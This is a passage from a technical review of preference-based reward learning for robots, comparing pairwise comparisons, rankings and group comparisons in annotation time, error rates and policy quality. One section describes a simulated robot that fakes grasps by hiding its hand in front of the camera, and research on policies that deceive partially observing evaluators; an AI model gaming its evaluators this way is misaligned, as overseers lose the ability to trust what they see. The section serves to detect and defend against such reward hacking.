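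This is weaker support for ranking than it seems. The Bradley-Terry figure describes the probability of one pair's outcome, while the Plackett-Luce figure describes the probability of a complete order. If both models give P and Q the same returns, they give the same probability that P beats Q, so the swing from 50% to 99.5% is equally large under both. The experiment used only pairwise data, and the proofs assume that people's preferences contain no loops. A ranking can put P and Q on the same screen so that the annotator compares them directly, but a pairwise query can do the same if the program chooses that pair.

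### When other clips change the answer

Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other clips are shown. This assumption fails when some clips are nearly identical.

With only A and B on the screen, the annotator picks B 27% of the time. If we add A′, another recording that looks almost the same as A and also has a return of 2, Plackett-Luce predicts that B's share will fall to 16%, because the model assumes that the annotator's errors on A and A′ are independent. But an annotator who misjudges A will probably misjudge A′ in the same way. If the two errors are identical, the annotator still picks B 27% of the time. Fitting Plackett-Luce to these best picks then puts A only 0.31 above B, when the true gap is 1.

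Clips from the same policy often look alike, so this is a realistic risk. Choosing clips that are far apart, as CMA-ES-IG does, reduces the risk. Full rankings broken into pairs also avoid this error, because A still ranks above B 73% of the time.

Another clip can also change the annotator's standard of judgment. Seeing a robot smash a glass may make the annotator pay more attention to safety when ranking the other clips. The clips' values then change, and neither way of fitting the ranking can correct for this.

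### Unequal errors

The standard model also assumes that annotators make equally large errors at every rank. It gives C a 73% chance of finishing above D, whether the annotator compares the two directly or ranks them last among six videos. But annotators may take less care with the last places or remember those clips less well. If their errors are twice as large there, C finishes above D only 62% of the time, and fitting the model gives a gap of 0.5 instead of the true gap of 1. The reward model then underestimates the difference between these two kinds of failure.

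A program could estimate a separate error size for each position, but it would need more data. Careful annotators and those who often guess should also have separate error sizes. If annotators want different things, the program may need a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models.

Some disagreements do not fit a single value per clip, however large the error. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) starts instead from a preference margin for each pair of outcomes. The margin is positive if the first outcome is preferred, zero if neither is, and changes sign when the outcomes swap places. In the Bradley-Terry model, the margin must be a difference between two returns, which rules out loops such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A general margin allows loops, but the program then no longer has one reward function to give to an ordinary reinforcement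 learning algorithm.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

All the formulas so far assume that people judge a clip by the sum of its step rewards. They may judge instead how good the robot's decisions were. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a model based on regret, which is the amount of return that the robot gives up by not acting in the best possible way. In a deterministic environment,

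regret = V*(start) − R(clip) − V*(end)

where V* is the highest return that the robot could still earn from a given state. The probability formula keeps its shape, but negative regret replaces the return.

Regret can explain why people prefer a clip in which the robot approaches its goal to one in which it retreats, even if both have the same return. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal, and each clip shows two steps, so both returns are −2. The regret is 0 for approaching by the shortest route and 4 for retreating, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that people will choose the approach 98% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) appeals to readers' intuition for this preference with a similar pair, in which both returns are −2 and the worse clip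 has a regret of 4.

Knox and colleagues found that regret described real people's choices better than summed reward did and led to better learned rewards. They left tests with deep neural networks to later work. Regret is hard to calculate in practice because it requires V*, which depends on the best possible behaviour, and the program cannot identify that behaviour until it has learned the reward.

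*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids this by training the policy directly on people's answers, without a reward function. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action (how it compares with the best behaviour from that state) is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy would choose it. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the step rewards. For rankings, the method makes the same substitution in the Plackett-Luce formula.

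## How ranking and pairwise comparison differ in time, errors and results

In theory, ranking four clips is slightly more useful than making four separate comparisons, provided people make no larger errors when they rank. Whether to ask for a ranking depends on how long people take and how often they get it wrong. Time per screen is how long an annotator spends on one query, and time per clip is that time divided by the number of clips shown. Neither shows whether the robot learns more, so the most useful measure is the quality of the trained policy per minute of annotation.

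No published study appears to have asked people to judge the same robot videos by both ranking and pairwise comparison. Katkuri and colleagues tested both formats, but with a vision-language model as the annotator. Dennler and colleagues had people rank three robot motions at a time, but had no group that compared pairs. The evidence from people therefore comes from related studies, which compare pairs with single clips, with lists of texts and photographs, or with groups of robot videos.

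### One clip or two

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured how quickly people judge robot clips of one to two seconds. Twenty people spent 30 minutes sorting single clips into two classes and 30 minutes choosing between the two clips in a pair, in random order. They made 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so a comparison took about 60% longer. But each comparison covered two clips, so comparing took less time per clip, at 3.4 seconds against 4.3 for rating.

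The avatar study by Wolfert and colleagues seemed to contradict this because its participants were faster when comparing, but every page in that study showed two videos in either format. In both studies, people took less time per clip with pairs.

People take longer to compare clips that look alike. On the Cheetah task, where the robot had to run as fast as possible, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly for this reason.

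After equal labelling time, ratings produced policies about as good as those from comparisons, or better. Seven people trained each of the two robots with a known true reward. Ratings led more consistently among the three best participants on each task, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers picked out those participants afterwards. Participants found comparing more demanding and felt more successful when rating, yet they liked the two formats equally. Kharyal and colleagues also report a low mental workload for people rating robot clips, but nobody in their study compared pairs.

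Longer videos take far more time to compare. In the preliminary study for *FARPLS*, participants took an average of 15.4 minutes (range 6 to 22) to compare 36 pairs of pick-and-place videos. Participants in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), who watched videos of an assistive robot from two camera angles, were even slower, completing about 41 comparisons before reaching the 30-minute limit.

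| Videos compared | Seconds per pair | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, clips of about 1.5 seconds (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Simulated robots, clips of 1–2 seconds (*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*) | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Pick-and-place (*FARPLS*) | 26 | 13 |
| Assistive robot, two camera angles (*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*) | 44 | 22 |

The assistive-robot study found that pairwise comparison caused severe fatigue, while a questionnaire took participants 4 minutes 10 seconds and feedback in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds. But the study set out to compare every possible pair of 18 versions of the robot's behaviour, which meant 153 comparisons. Sorting the versions by binary insertion would have taken at most 59. The fatigue therefore came partly from comparing every pair, which reward learning does not require.

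*Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) tested this kind of saving on medical images. Comparing every pair of 50 images takes 1,225 answers, while sorting them took an average of 209. When sorting, the raters agreed with each other just as well and spent more time on each answer. The researchers suspect that people rushed when they knew how many comparisons lay ahead. A short time per answer can therefore mean that the question is easy or that the annotator has stopped looking carefully.

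### Mental effort

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four ways of teaching a machine. Of their 144 online participants, half worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with captions for images. Each person tried all four methods, with five questions for each. In the lander task, the methods were:

- showing, or flying the lander with the keyboard
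- categorising, or giving one video a thumbs up or down
- sorting, or choosing the better of two videos
- evaluating, or marking the best part of one video with a slider

Sorting took significantly longer than showing or categorising, and participants were less confident in their answers. They also rated it as more mentally demanding than categorising. Evaluating took the longest and felt the hardest.

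The researchers also measured effort indirectly. During each question, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when the main task takes more of their attention. In the lander task, the only significant difference on this measure was between showing and categorising, so the extra effort participants reported when comparing two videos did not appear in their reactions. They still preferred sorting to categorising overall, and ranked only showing higher.

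Sorting in this study always meant choosing between two options, so the results do not show how much harder a longer ranking would be. Koppol and colleagues expected effort to grow with the number of possible answers, which rises from 2 for a pair to 24 for a ranking of four. But showing was among the easiest methods, even though it allows far more possible answers than the others. The number of possible orders is therefore a poor predictor of how tiring a ranking will be.

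### Lists of summaries and photographs

Ou and colleagues tested lists against pairs directly, in a paper they wrote in 2022 and published in 2026. Their 360 participants judged news summaries or colour-adjusted photographs, so nobody had to remember a movement. Thirty people used each of six interfaces for each task:

- a slider for one item
- a choice between two items, with ties
- a slider for each of several items
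- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties and gaps, in which people placed items in boxes from "Terrible" to "Excellent"

Every interface also had an "I don't know" option. Participants each worked on three articles or three photographs. After each answer, a program proposed new versions. It sampled broadly at first, then from the fifth round used the earlier answers to predict what the person would like. From then on, participants could stop when satisfied, and the program stopped after 20 rounds.

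Rankings took significantly longer per screen than pairs in both tasks. Ou and colleagues report no significant difference per item, and conclude that people can judge more items in a list without spending longer on each one. Converting the coefficients in their regression table into seconds supports this conclusion for summaries but not for photographs.

| Task | Pair, per screen | Pair, per item | Ranking with gaps, per screen | Ranking with gaps, per item |
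|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40 s | 19 s | 67 s | 18 s |
| Photographs | 7 s | 3.4 s | 22 s | 5.5 s |

These times imply lists of about four items. The same table shows a statistically significant difference per photograph, although the paper's text contradicts this. One possible explanation is that people judging summaries spend most of their time reading in either format. A photograph takes only a glance, so more of the time goes into comparing, and a list requires more comparing per item. Robot videos could follow either pattern, because watching takes a fixed time, as reading does, but a list may also require replays.

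A ranking screen took about 1.7 times as long as a pair for summaries and 3.1 times as long for photographs. If a ranking of four is worth about four comparisons, it should give more information per minute in both tasks. But plain rankings did not significantly improve the program's search compared with pairs, and lists did not reliably reduce the number of rounds people needed. Ou and colleagues suggest that their rankings did too little to reduce inconsistent answers, and that a search program designed for lists might have made better use of the rankings.

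They recommend ranking with gaps, which they say led to better results than pairs or plain rankings. Their main evidence is the program's estimate of how much people liked the options, which is not an independent check because it comes from the same answers. By this estimate, ranking with gaps did better for photographs, but for summaries the text and the table are inconsistent about whether ranking with gaps beat pairs.

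People declared more ties when ranking than when comparing pairs, partly because a ranking of four items contains six pairs and so gives more chances for a tie. They declared the most ties in the ranking with gaps. In the photograph task, they also chose "I don't know" less often in the ranking with gaps than when comparing pairs. This fits the earlier finding that some people choose "I don't know" when they mean that two items are equal.

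The results on satisfaction are unclear. Ou and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied with lists than with pairs. For summaries, they report average scores of 63.75 out of 100 for pairs and 73.67 for rankings with ties, but their regression table implies the opposite order, with about 69 for pairs and 59 for rankings. For photographs, the table implies about 58 for pairs and 64 for rankings. Scores for the ranking with gaps did not differ significantly from those for pairs in either task.

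### Comparing groups of robot videos

Kompatscher and colleagues tested a different way to show many clips at once, this time with robot videos. The annotator looks at two groups of clips and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The annotator doesn't order the clips within each group, so this is not a full ranking.

To make useful groups, the program first has to find clips that resemble each other. It works as follows.

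1. The program measures how similar the robot's movements are in each pair of clips. It stretches or compresses them in time first, so that a fast and a slow version of the same movement count as similar.
2. It joins the most similar clips into small groups, then joins those into larger ones.
3. It displays the result as a circular chart. Each segment of the inner ring is one clip, and the segments further out are groups of increasing size.
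4. The annotator clicks on two groups, and the videos in each appear side by side.
5. The annotator can remove a clip that doesn't fit or move it to the other group, then picks the better group.

Coloured lines across the chart show which clips the annotator has already compared. Grey lines mark suggested next comparisons. The chart leaves out the program's predicted rewards because they could influence the annotator.

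The program ranks its suggestions with a score for each pair of groups:

score = V_between / (r × V_within + ε)

V_between is how much three reward models disagree, on average, about pairs with one clip from each group. V_within is the same measure for pairs from the same group, r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high score means the reward models agree about the clips inside each group but not about how the two groups compare, and that the groups are similar in size.

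Once the annotator picks a group, the program turns that choice into preference pairs. If the two groups contain m and n clips, there are m × n possible pairs between them. Kompatscher and colleagues sample only max(m, n) of these, chosen so that every clip appears at least once. For groups of five and three clips, this gives 5 pairs instead of 15.

The researchers first tried using every pair, as an earlier system called CLRVis did, but the policies often settled on mediocre behaviour that small changes could not improve. They think the smaller sample helps by keeping the reward model from fitting a poor reward too closely. An annotator who prefers one group as a whole may not think its worst clip beats the best clip in the other group, so using all 15 pairs would give one rough judgement the weight of 15 separate ones.

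The smaller sample also limits how much the format can help. Two groups of four clips produce four preference pairs, as many as four ordinary comparisons of the same eight clips. Any gain therefore has to come from people judging similar clips faster in groups, from groups of unequal size, or from a better choice of what to compare.

### Simulated annotators on six tasks

Kompatscher and colleagues first tested the method with three simulated annotators. Two compared clips chosen by the program, one in pairs and the other in groups of up to eight. The third chose its own groups, to imitate a person exploring the chart. The researchers trained five policies per annotator on each of six tasks, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The table shows the average final reward, where higher is better.

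| Task | Pairs | Groups chosen by the program | Groups chosen by the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

To combine the tasks, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. They report that the average rescaled reward was 69.34% higher with annotator-chosen groups than with pairs, a significant difference, and 41.3% higher with program-chosen groups, which was not significant. These percentages are probably differences on the rescaled measure, not ratios of reward, since the reported gap between the two kinds of group is exactly 69.34 − 41.3 = 28.04. In the raw rewards, the gains were large on the three walking and hopping robots, but there was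 almost no gain on MountainCar or GridWorld.

Groups also produced more preferences. On average, the simulated annotators supplied 400 preferences from pairs, 690 from groups they chose themselves and 1,209 from groups chosen by the program. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same number of preferences for each method. In this second test, program-chosen groups did significantly worse than pairs, with an average rescaled score of −0.003 compared with 0.582. Annotator-chosen groups scored 0.920, but their lead over pairs was not significant.

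A label from a program-chosen group is thus less useful than a label from a direct comparison, but the format made up for this by producing more labels. Choosing the groups well seems to help more, but the simulated annotator used the true returns to choose groups that ranged evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. This was an unfair advantage, because a person can see that one clip looks better than another but can't see the return of either.

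The simulation also measures its budget in answers instead of minutes. Judging two groups of eight clips used no more of the budget than judging two single clips, although a person would have to watch 16 videos.

### Ten experts, 21 minutes each way

Kompatscher and colleagues measured time in their user study, in which ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work taught Hopper to move forward. Each participant used both the pairwise and group interfaces, and the researchers balanced the order. With each interface, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds. The reward model and policy trained for about two minutes after each round, then produced new videos.

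| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences in the same time | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Share of preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten participants supplied more preferences with the group interface than with pairs. For every 100 preferences they gave with pairs, about 13 were wrong. In the same time, they gave about 187 with the group interface, of which about 20 were wrong. The group interface produced more wrong labels in total, but also 91% more correct ones.

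The lower error rate makes sense if each group contains similar clips, because misjudging one clip matters less when several others show the same behaviour. But participants could also pick comparisons that were easy to judge, which may have reduced errors too. They found their own comparisons about a third of the time and followed the program's suggestions for the rest.

After equal annotation time, the average reward was 60.9% higher with groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Groups gave the better policy in seven of the ten cases and produced the four best policies overall. Among these studies, this comparison comes closest to measuring the quality of a robot policy per minute of annotation for a format with more than two clips. FCAI's *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a summary from the Finnish research centre involved in the study,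 says the robots performed up to 60% better and notes that the number of participants was limited.

Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but they found the pairwise interface easier to use. Even the participant who trained the best policy with groups called the pairwise interface quick and "less cognitively demanding". Another said the group interface took several rounds to get used to. Participants had 30 minutes of training before the two sessions, longer than they spent giving feedback with either interface. People without their expertise might need more training.

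Unlike the pairwise interface, the group interface let participants judge several clips together and also let them see all the behaviour and choose what to compare. The results cannot show which of these differences helped. A pairwise interface with the same chart might have provided some of the benefit. The group format is also limited in scale, and Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round.

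### When each format did better

Pairwise comparisons took less time per screen than rankings in both of Ou and colleagues' tasks, and less time per item for photographs. The experts in the robot study also found pairs easier to use than groups. When the number of labels was fixed, simulated pairs did better than groups chosen by the program, because each label came from a direct judgement.

Lists used people's time best when each item was slow to take in. Adding summaries to the screen increased the total time but not the time per summary. Ou and colleagues recommend lists when a program can ask only a few questions, and pairs when fast decisions matter most. Their results do not show that a plain ranking leads to a better outcome than pairs, even where it should provide more information per minute.

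Rankings also help when a program has to learn from people with different preferences without knowing who gave which answer, as in the banana study by Myers and colleagues. Bıyık explains that pairwise comparisons cannot in general separate these people's preferences, however many comparisons the program collects. Rankings lose this advantage if the program can record who gave each answer and has enough answers to learn each person's preferences separately.

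Dennler and colleagues found that rankings are easier when the clips differ clearly. Their pilot study also showed that people needed a way to return to motions they had already seen, so the researchers added a box where participants could keep a favourite. Group comparisons instead need similar clips within each group and a visible difference between the two groups. They worked best with trained annotators who had time to explore.

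The time people take to compare two robot videos gives a rough limit on how long a ranking can take and still provide more information per minute. If a ranking of four videos provides as much information as four comparisons, and each comparison takes 7 seconds, as in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, the ranking has to take less than 28 seconds. For the pick-and-place videos in *FARPLS*, the limit would be about 100 seconds. These limits assume that people judge four clips as accurately as two. If they skip replays or guess the order of the middle clips, the ranking provides less information and has to be faster still.

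## Finding labelling errors and real disagreement

Suppose 100 people compare clip C, in which the mug tips over on the shelf, with clip D, in which the arm never delivers the mug. Seventy choose C and 30 choose D. Some of the 30 may have clicked the wrong button or watched carelessly. The video may have left out something that would have changed their minds. Or they may really think a tipped mug is worse than no mug.

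A reward model treats labelling slips, missing information and differing preferences all as noise, but they need different remedies. Asking labellers to compare the same videos again corrects slips, a better view of the robot's behaviour supplies missing information, and people who want different things may need different rewards.

| Cause | Same person sees the pair again | Different people see the pair | Further sign |
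|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The answer often changes | They disagree about as often as one person does with their own earlier answer | Errors shrink with rest, replays or a clearer interface |
| Clips that hide what matters | The answer usually stays the same | They usually agree | Answers change when people see another camera view or a sensor reading |
| Different preferences | The answer usually stays the same | They disagree much more often than one person does with their own earlier answer | People give different reasons for their choices |

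### Asking the same question twice

If nobody answers twice and nobody can declare a tie, the program cannot tell slips from different preferences, however many answers it collects. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous forced choices, where the program does not know who gave which answer. Such data reveal only the share of people who chose each clip. At least three situations could produce the 70% share for clip C:

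- **Slips.** Everyone finds the pair hard, and each answer has a 70% chance of being C.
- **Hidden ties.** On 40% of viewings, the annotator thinks C is better. On the other 60%, the annotator sees no difference and clicks at random.
- **Two camps.** Three quarters of the annotators prefer C and one quarter prefer D, but everyone picks the wrong clip 10% of the time.

| Situation | Choose C | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Declare a tie, if allowed |
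|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Hidden ties | 70% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Two camps | 70% | 42% | 18% | 0% |

Repeated questions identify the two camps, and a tie button identifies the hidden ties. Neither check can replace the other.

Saravanan and colleagues also show how to measure lasting disagreement. Code a choice of C as +1 and a choice of D as −1, and take each person's average answer over many imagined repeats. The variance of these averages across people, τ, is the part of the disagreement that would remain if slips cancelled out. It satisfies

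disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ / 2

In the two-camps example, three quarters of the people average 0.8 and the rest average −0.8. The variance of these averages is 0.48, and half of that, 0.24, is the difference between 42% and 18%.

Measuring τ for a single pair of clips takes many answers. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary answers per question and up to 64 repeats in tests on artificial data. Robotics teams rarely have that many answers for one pair, but they can average the two kinds of disagreement over many pairs to find out how much lasting disagreement there is overall.

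The formula assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. If an annotator recognises the pair and repeats a mistaken answer, the mistake stays hidden and lasting disagreement looks larger than it is, so the program should leave many other queries between the two showings. Stable differences between people can also come from consistent mistakes rather than different values. Someone who misunderstands the instruction, or never notices collisions, will give the same wrong answer every time. Asking a few people to explain their choices can reveal this.

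### Swapped sides and circular answers

A repeated pair should sometimes appear with its clips swapped. Suppose an annotator cannot decide on 20 of 100 pairs and always clicks the left clip for those. If the program repeats all the pairs unchanged, the annotator gives the same answers and looks perfectly reliable. If it swaps the clips, the annotator chooses a different clip in those 20 pairs. The habit also shows up without repeats, because the annotator chooses the left clip about 60% of the time when the sides are random.

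Another check is to look for circular answers. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer does not fit a single ranking. Someone who guesses on all three pairs produces a loop a quarter of the time. With the reward model's returns for the mug clips (2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C), the Bradley-Terry model predicts a loop about 13% of the time, so an occasional loop is normal.

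The direction of the loops is more revealing. Under Bradley-Terry, the loop A over B over C over A is exactly as likely as its reverse, whatever the returns. If one direction is clearly more common, random errors around a single set of values cannot explain it. Equivalently, the log-odds of the three comparisons should add up to zero:

ln odds(A ≻ B) + ln odds(B ≻ C) + ln odds(C ≻ A) = 0

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies a method for training language models on comparisons, builds a test from such triangles. Its measure is zero exactly when the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model. Preferences can fail the test even when the clips have a clear order. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the preferences contain no loop, but Bradley-Terry predicts from the first two results that A should beat C 69% of the time.

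Pooled answers can contain a loop even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people rank three clips, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a loop. The program should therefore check each person's answers for loops before checking the pooled answers.

A single ranking cannot contain a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so checking rankings for consistency requires queries that share clips. If a new six-clip query includes three clips from an earlier one, the two rankings repeat three pairwise comparisons without an extra screen. These checks are especially useful when the program builds a sorted list, because one labelling mistake can put several pairs in the wrong order.

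### FARPLS: helping annotators notice more

Consistency checks find labelling mistakes after they happen, while the system in *FARPLS* (Feature-Augmented Robot trajectory Preference Labeling System) is meant to prevent them by pointing out details annotators might miss.

Its design came from the preliminary study of 12 people, most of whom knew little about robotics. After comparing videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin, they watched recordings of their screens and explained their choices. The researchers found three main problems.

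Participants had trouble settling on criteria because they did not yet know what the robot could do. One thought knocking over a can was serious because the robot couldn't pick it up, but changed his priorities after seeing it do so. His early and late answers could therefore conflict even if he made no mistakes. Participants also missed details, such as a light collision between the can and the table, and got bored. One called the work "incredibly tedious".

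The researchers drew up a list of 11 features that people might care about, grouped under safety, efficiency and quality of movement. They include collisions, contact force, path length, power use, smoothness and the position of the grip. FARPLS uses them in several ways:

- **Unusual features.** For each clip, the system finds the feature that is furthest from the average, measured in standard deviations. A chart shows where the clip falls among all the recorded runs.
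- **Keyframes.** Buttons jump to important moments, such as a collision, the pick-up or the release, and replay them in a loop. The system shows each moment from the camera that captures it best.
- **Order of the pairs.** The program groups similar runs and starts with pairs from groups the annotator has not seen, so that people learn the range of behaviour early. It then takes account of how similar the clips are, how familiar the annotator is with their groups and how much other annotators have disagreed.
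- **Repeat checks.** After the first 15 pairs, and then after every 10, the system repeats an earlier pair. It praises a consistent answer and suggests a break after an inconsistent one.

In the main study, 42 new participants each labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. Half used FARPLS and half used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. The pairs came from 30 successful runs.

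| Average per participant | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Support in spotting relevant features (1–7) | 4.10 | 5.76 |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in the labels (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in mental effort and confidence were not statistically significant, but the other four were. People who used the plain interface were less consistent than the FARPLS group but almost as confident, so an annotator's confidence is a poor substitute for repeating questions.

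Repeat agreement also gives a rough error rate. If a person makes independent slips with probability e, two answers to the same pair differ with probability 2e(1 − e). By this formula, the error rate was about 12% with the plain interface and 6% with FARPLS. But people answered more slowly with FARPLS, which almost cancels the benefit of fewer errors. A two-way answer conveys at most 0.47 bits at the higher error rate and 0.68 bits at the lower one, so at the speeds in the study, the plain interface yielded about 2.4 bits per minute and FARPLS about 2.5. FARPLS makes more sense when there are few clips to compare or when errors do more damage, as in a sorted list.

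These estimates assume that every pair is equally hard, and each participant had only 10 repeats. Consistent labels can also be inaccurate. FARPLS may have made people more consistent partly by directing them to the same chart on both viewings, even if the feature on the chart mattered little to them. The researchers had too few labels to train and test a reward model, so it is unclear whether a robot would have learned better behaviour. They also did not test the highlights, keyframes, order and reminders separately.

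Participants took about 12 seconds per pair with the plain interface, less than half as long as in the preliminary study. They had more practice, and the main study excluded loading time.

### When the camera hides the mistake

Some features in FARPLS, such as contact force and power use, are not visible in the videos, so watching more carefully would not reveal them. The researchers interviewed the 21 people who had used the plain interface and found that 14 had not considered contact force and 18 had not considered power use.

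In the best-known example of a hidden failure, which OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot only appeared to grasp an object because its hand was between the object and the camera. A flat image shows little depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. Evaluators rewarded the apparent grasp, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

Repeated queries and agreement between annotators would not have exposed the trick. A person could watch the same clip ten times and see a successful grasp each time, and so could ten different people. Exposing it takes information from outside the video:

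- A camera at the side would show the gap between the hand and the object, and so would one looking down from above.
- Force sensors in the fingertips of a real robot would show no contact.
- The width of the gripper would show whether the fingers had closed further than a held object would allow.
- In simulation, the program can read the object's position and check whether it moves with the hand.
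- A longer clip could show the robot trying to lift the object and carry it away.

Ranking more clips from the original camera would not help, because annotators could rank apparent grasps above obvious drops but could not tell real grasps from fake ones. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If annotators see only part of what happens and the program assumes they see everything, the program learns how good the behaviour looks, even with infinitely many comparisons.

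Suppose holding the object is worth 10 and not holding it is worth 0. When annotators see an apparent grasp, they think it is 90% likely to be real, so they value it at 9. A robot that tries to grasp the object succeeds 60% of the time and visibly drops it otherwise.

| Behaviour | True average value | How good it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp the object | 6 | 5.4 |
| Always hiding it behind the hand | 0 | 9 |

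Training on the annotators' judgements therefore favours the fake. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because people overestimate the resulting policy more than they would overestimate the best policy. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices some real value to make a good impression, as a robot might by wasting time holding every object up to the camera. Under their assumptions, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of the two.

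The annotators in the example would judge better if they knew how often the robot faked a grasp. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if people know the policy exactly and reason perfectly about what it is likely to have done, which is unrealistic. They also study programs that account for what annotators believe about the parts they cannot see. These programs sometimes recover the right reward, but in other cases several rewards still fit the annotators' answers.

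Researchers can check a sample of clips with a second camera or sensor data. The sample should include the clips with the highest predicted returns, since training pushes the policy towards any behaviour that the reward model overvalues. If 60 randomly chosen clips from that group contain no fakes, the share of fakes in the group is probably below 5%. This estimate only covers fakes that the extra camera or sensor can detect.

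### Why pairs can hide two groups

If annotators still disagree after the researchers have dealt with labelling mistakes and poor camera views, a single reward may not describe what they all want. One solution is to use a separate reward for each group of annotators. But group membership may be unknown, and anonymous comparisons of two clips may not contain enough information to infer it.

Suppose half the annotators give clips A, B and C returns of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. In every pair, one group's preference exactly offsets the other's, so each clip wins 50% of the time. The same would happen with any returns, as long as the two groups' returns were opposite. A single reward model trained on these comparisons would score all the clips equally.

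If the first group instead gives B a return of 2, A 0 and C −2, and the second group again has the opposite preferences, every pair still comes out at 50%. No number of pairwise answers can therefore distinguish this population from the previous one. Rankings can, because under the Plackett-Luce model clip B comes second in 77% of rankings from the previous population, while clip A comes second in 77% of rankings from this one.

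A clear majority in pairwise data can favour the clip with the lower average return. Suppose 60% of people prefer clip P to clip Q by 3 units of return, and 40% prefer Q by 6 units. P wins about 57% of comparisons, but Q has the higher average return. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the average reward of people with different preferences cannot in general be learned from anonymous comparisons. Learning it would require more information about who wants what, or how strongly.

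### How many clips a ranking needs

Myers and colleagues treat the annotators as a mixture of M groups. Each group has its own reward and gives a fixed but unknown share of the answers. The probability of a ranking is the average of its Plackett-Luce probabilities under the different groups, weighted by their shares:

P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + α₂P₂(ranking) + … + α_M P_M(ranking)

Here α is a group's share of the answers and P is the probability of the ranking under that group's reward. The program estimates the shares and the rewards together.

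Myers and colleagues rely on a result that Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved for full rankings. With K clips per ranking, where K is at least 6, it is possible to identify M groups if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six clips can separate two groups, rankings of eight can separate six, and rankings of ten can separate 24. The result is "generic", meaning it can fail for exceptional combinations of rewards and shares. It also assumes unlimited data and annotators who follow Plackett-Luce, so it can't be used to estimate how many rankings a real project would need.

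The 2016 paper also proves that rankings of four items, rather than six, can separate two groups, though rankings of three cannot always do so. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that two groups can also be identified without full rankings, if annotators pick the best item from sets of two, three and four. For robot videos, this could spare annotators from ranking six clips at once, though they would probably have to give more answers.

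### Learning two preferences at once

Myers and colleagues first tested their method on 100 simulated pairs of annotators with different rewards. Each pair answered 15 queries, ranking six clips each time. A model with two rewards became more accurate as it received more rankings, while the average error of a model with one reward grew, mainly because of pairs with very different preferences.

They also compared ways of choosing the clips. One was to choose the ranking query with the highest information gain about both the rewards and the groups' shares. In simulation, this needed about 35% less data than random queries on LunarLander, the landing task, and about 25% less on the banana task with the Fetch robot. The rewards it learned for LunarLander also produced significantly better policies.

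In the LunarLander user study, each screen showed the 24 participants one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air, chosen at random with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The learning program was not given the instruction and had to infer from the rankings that there were two goals. Each person answered 15 queries chosen for information gain, 15 random queries and 10 test queries. Nine or ten rankings from the information-gain queries predicted the test answers as well as 15 from the random queries, so about 35% fewer rankings were needed.

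The Fetch study used the same numbers of queries, but the two preferences came from two real people. In each of the 13 groups, one person had a 60% chance of answering each query and the other had a 40% chance. Information gain helped early on, but the two methods performed almost equally by the end, with a saving of about 10%. The task was simpler, and the videos differed in only a few ways.

These savings come from choosing better queries, so they do not measure how much the two-reward model itself helped. Another test on the human data compares it with a single-reward model. Each model's score is the average log-probability it assigned to people's test rankings, and scores closer to zero are better.

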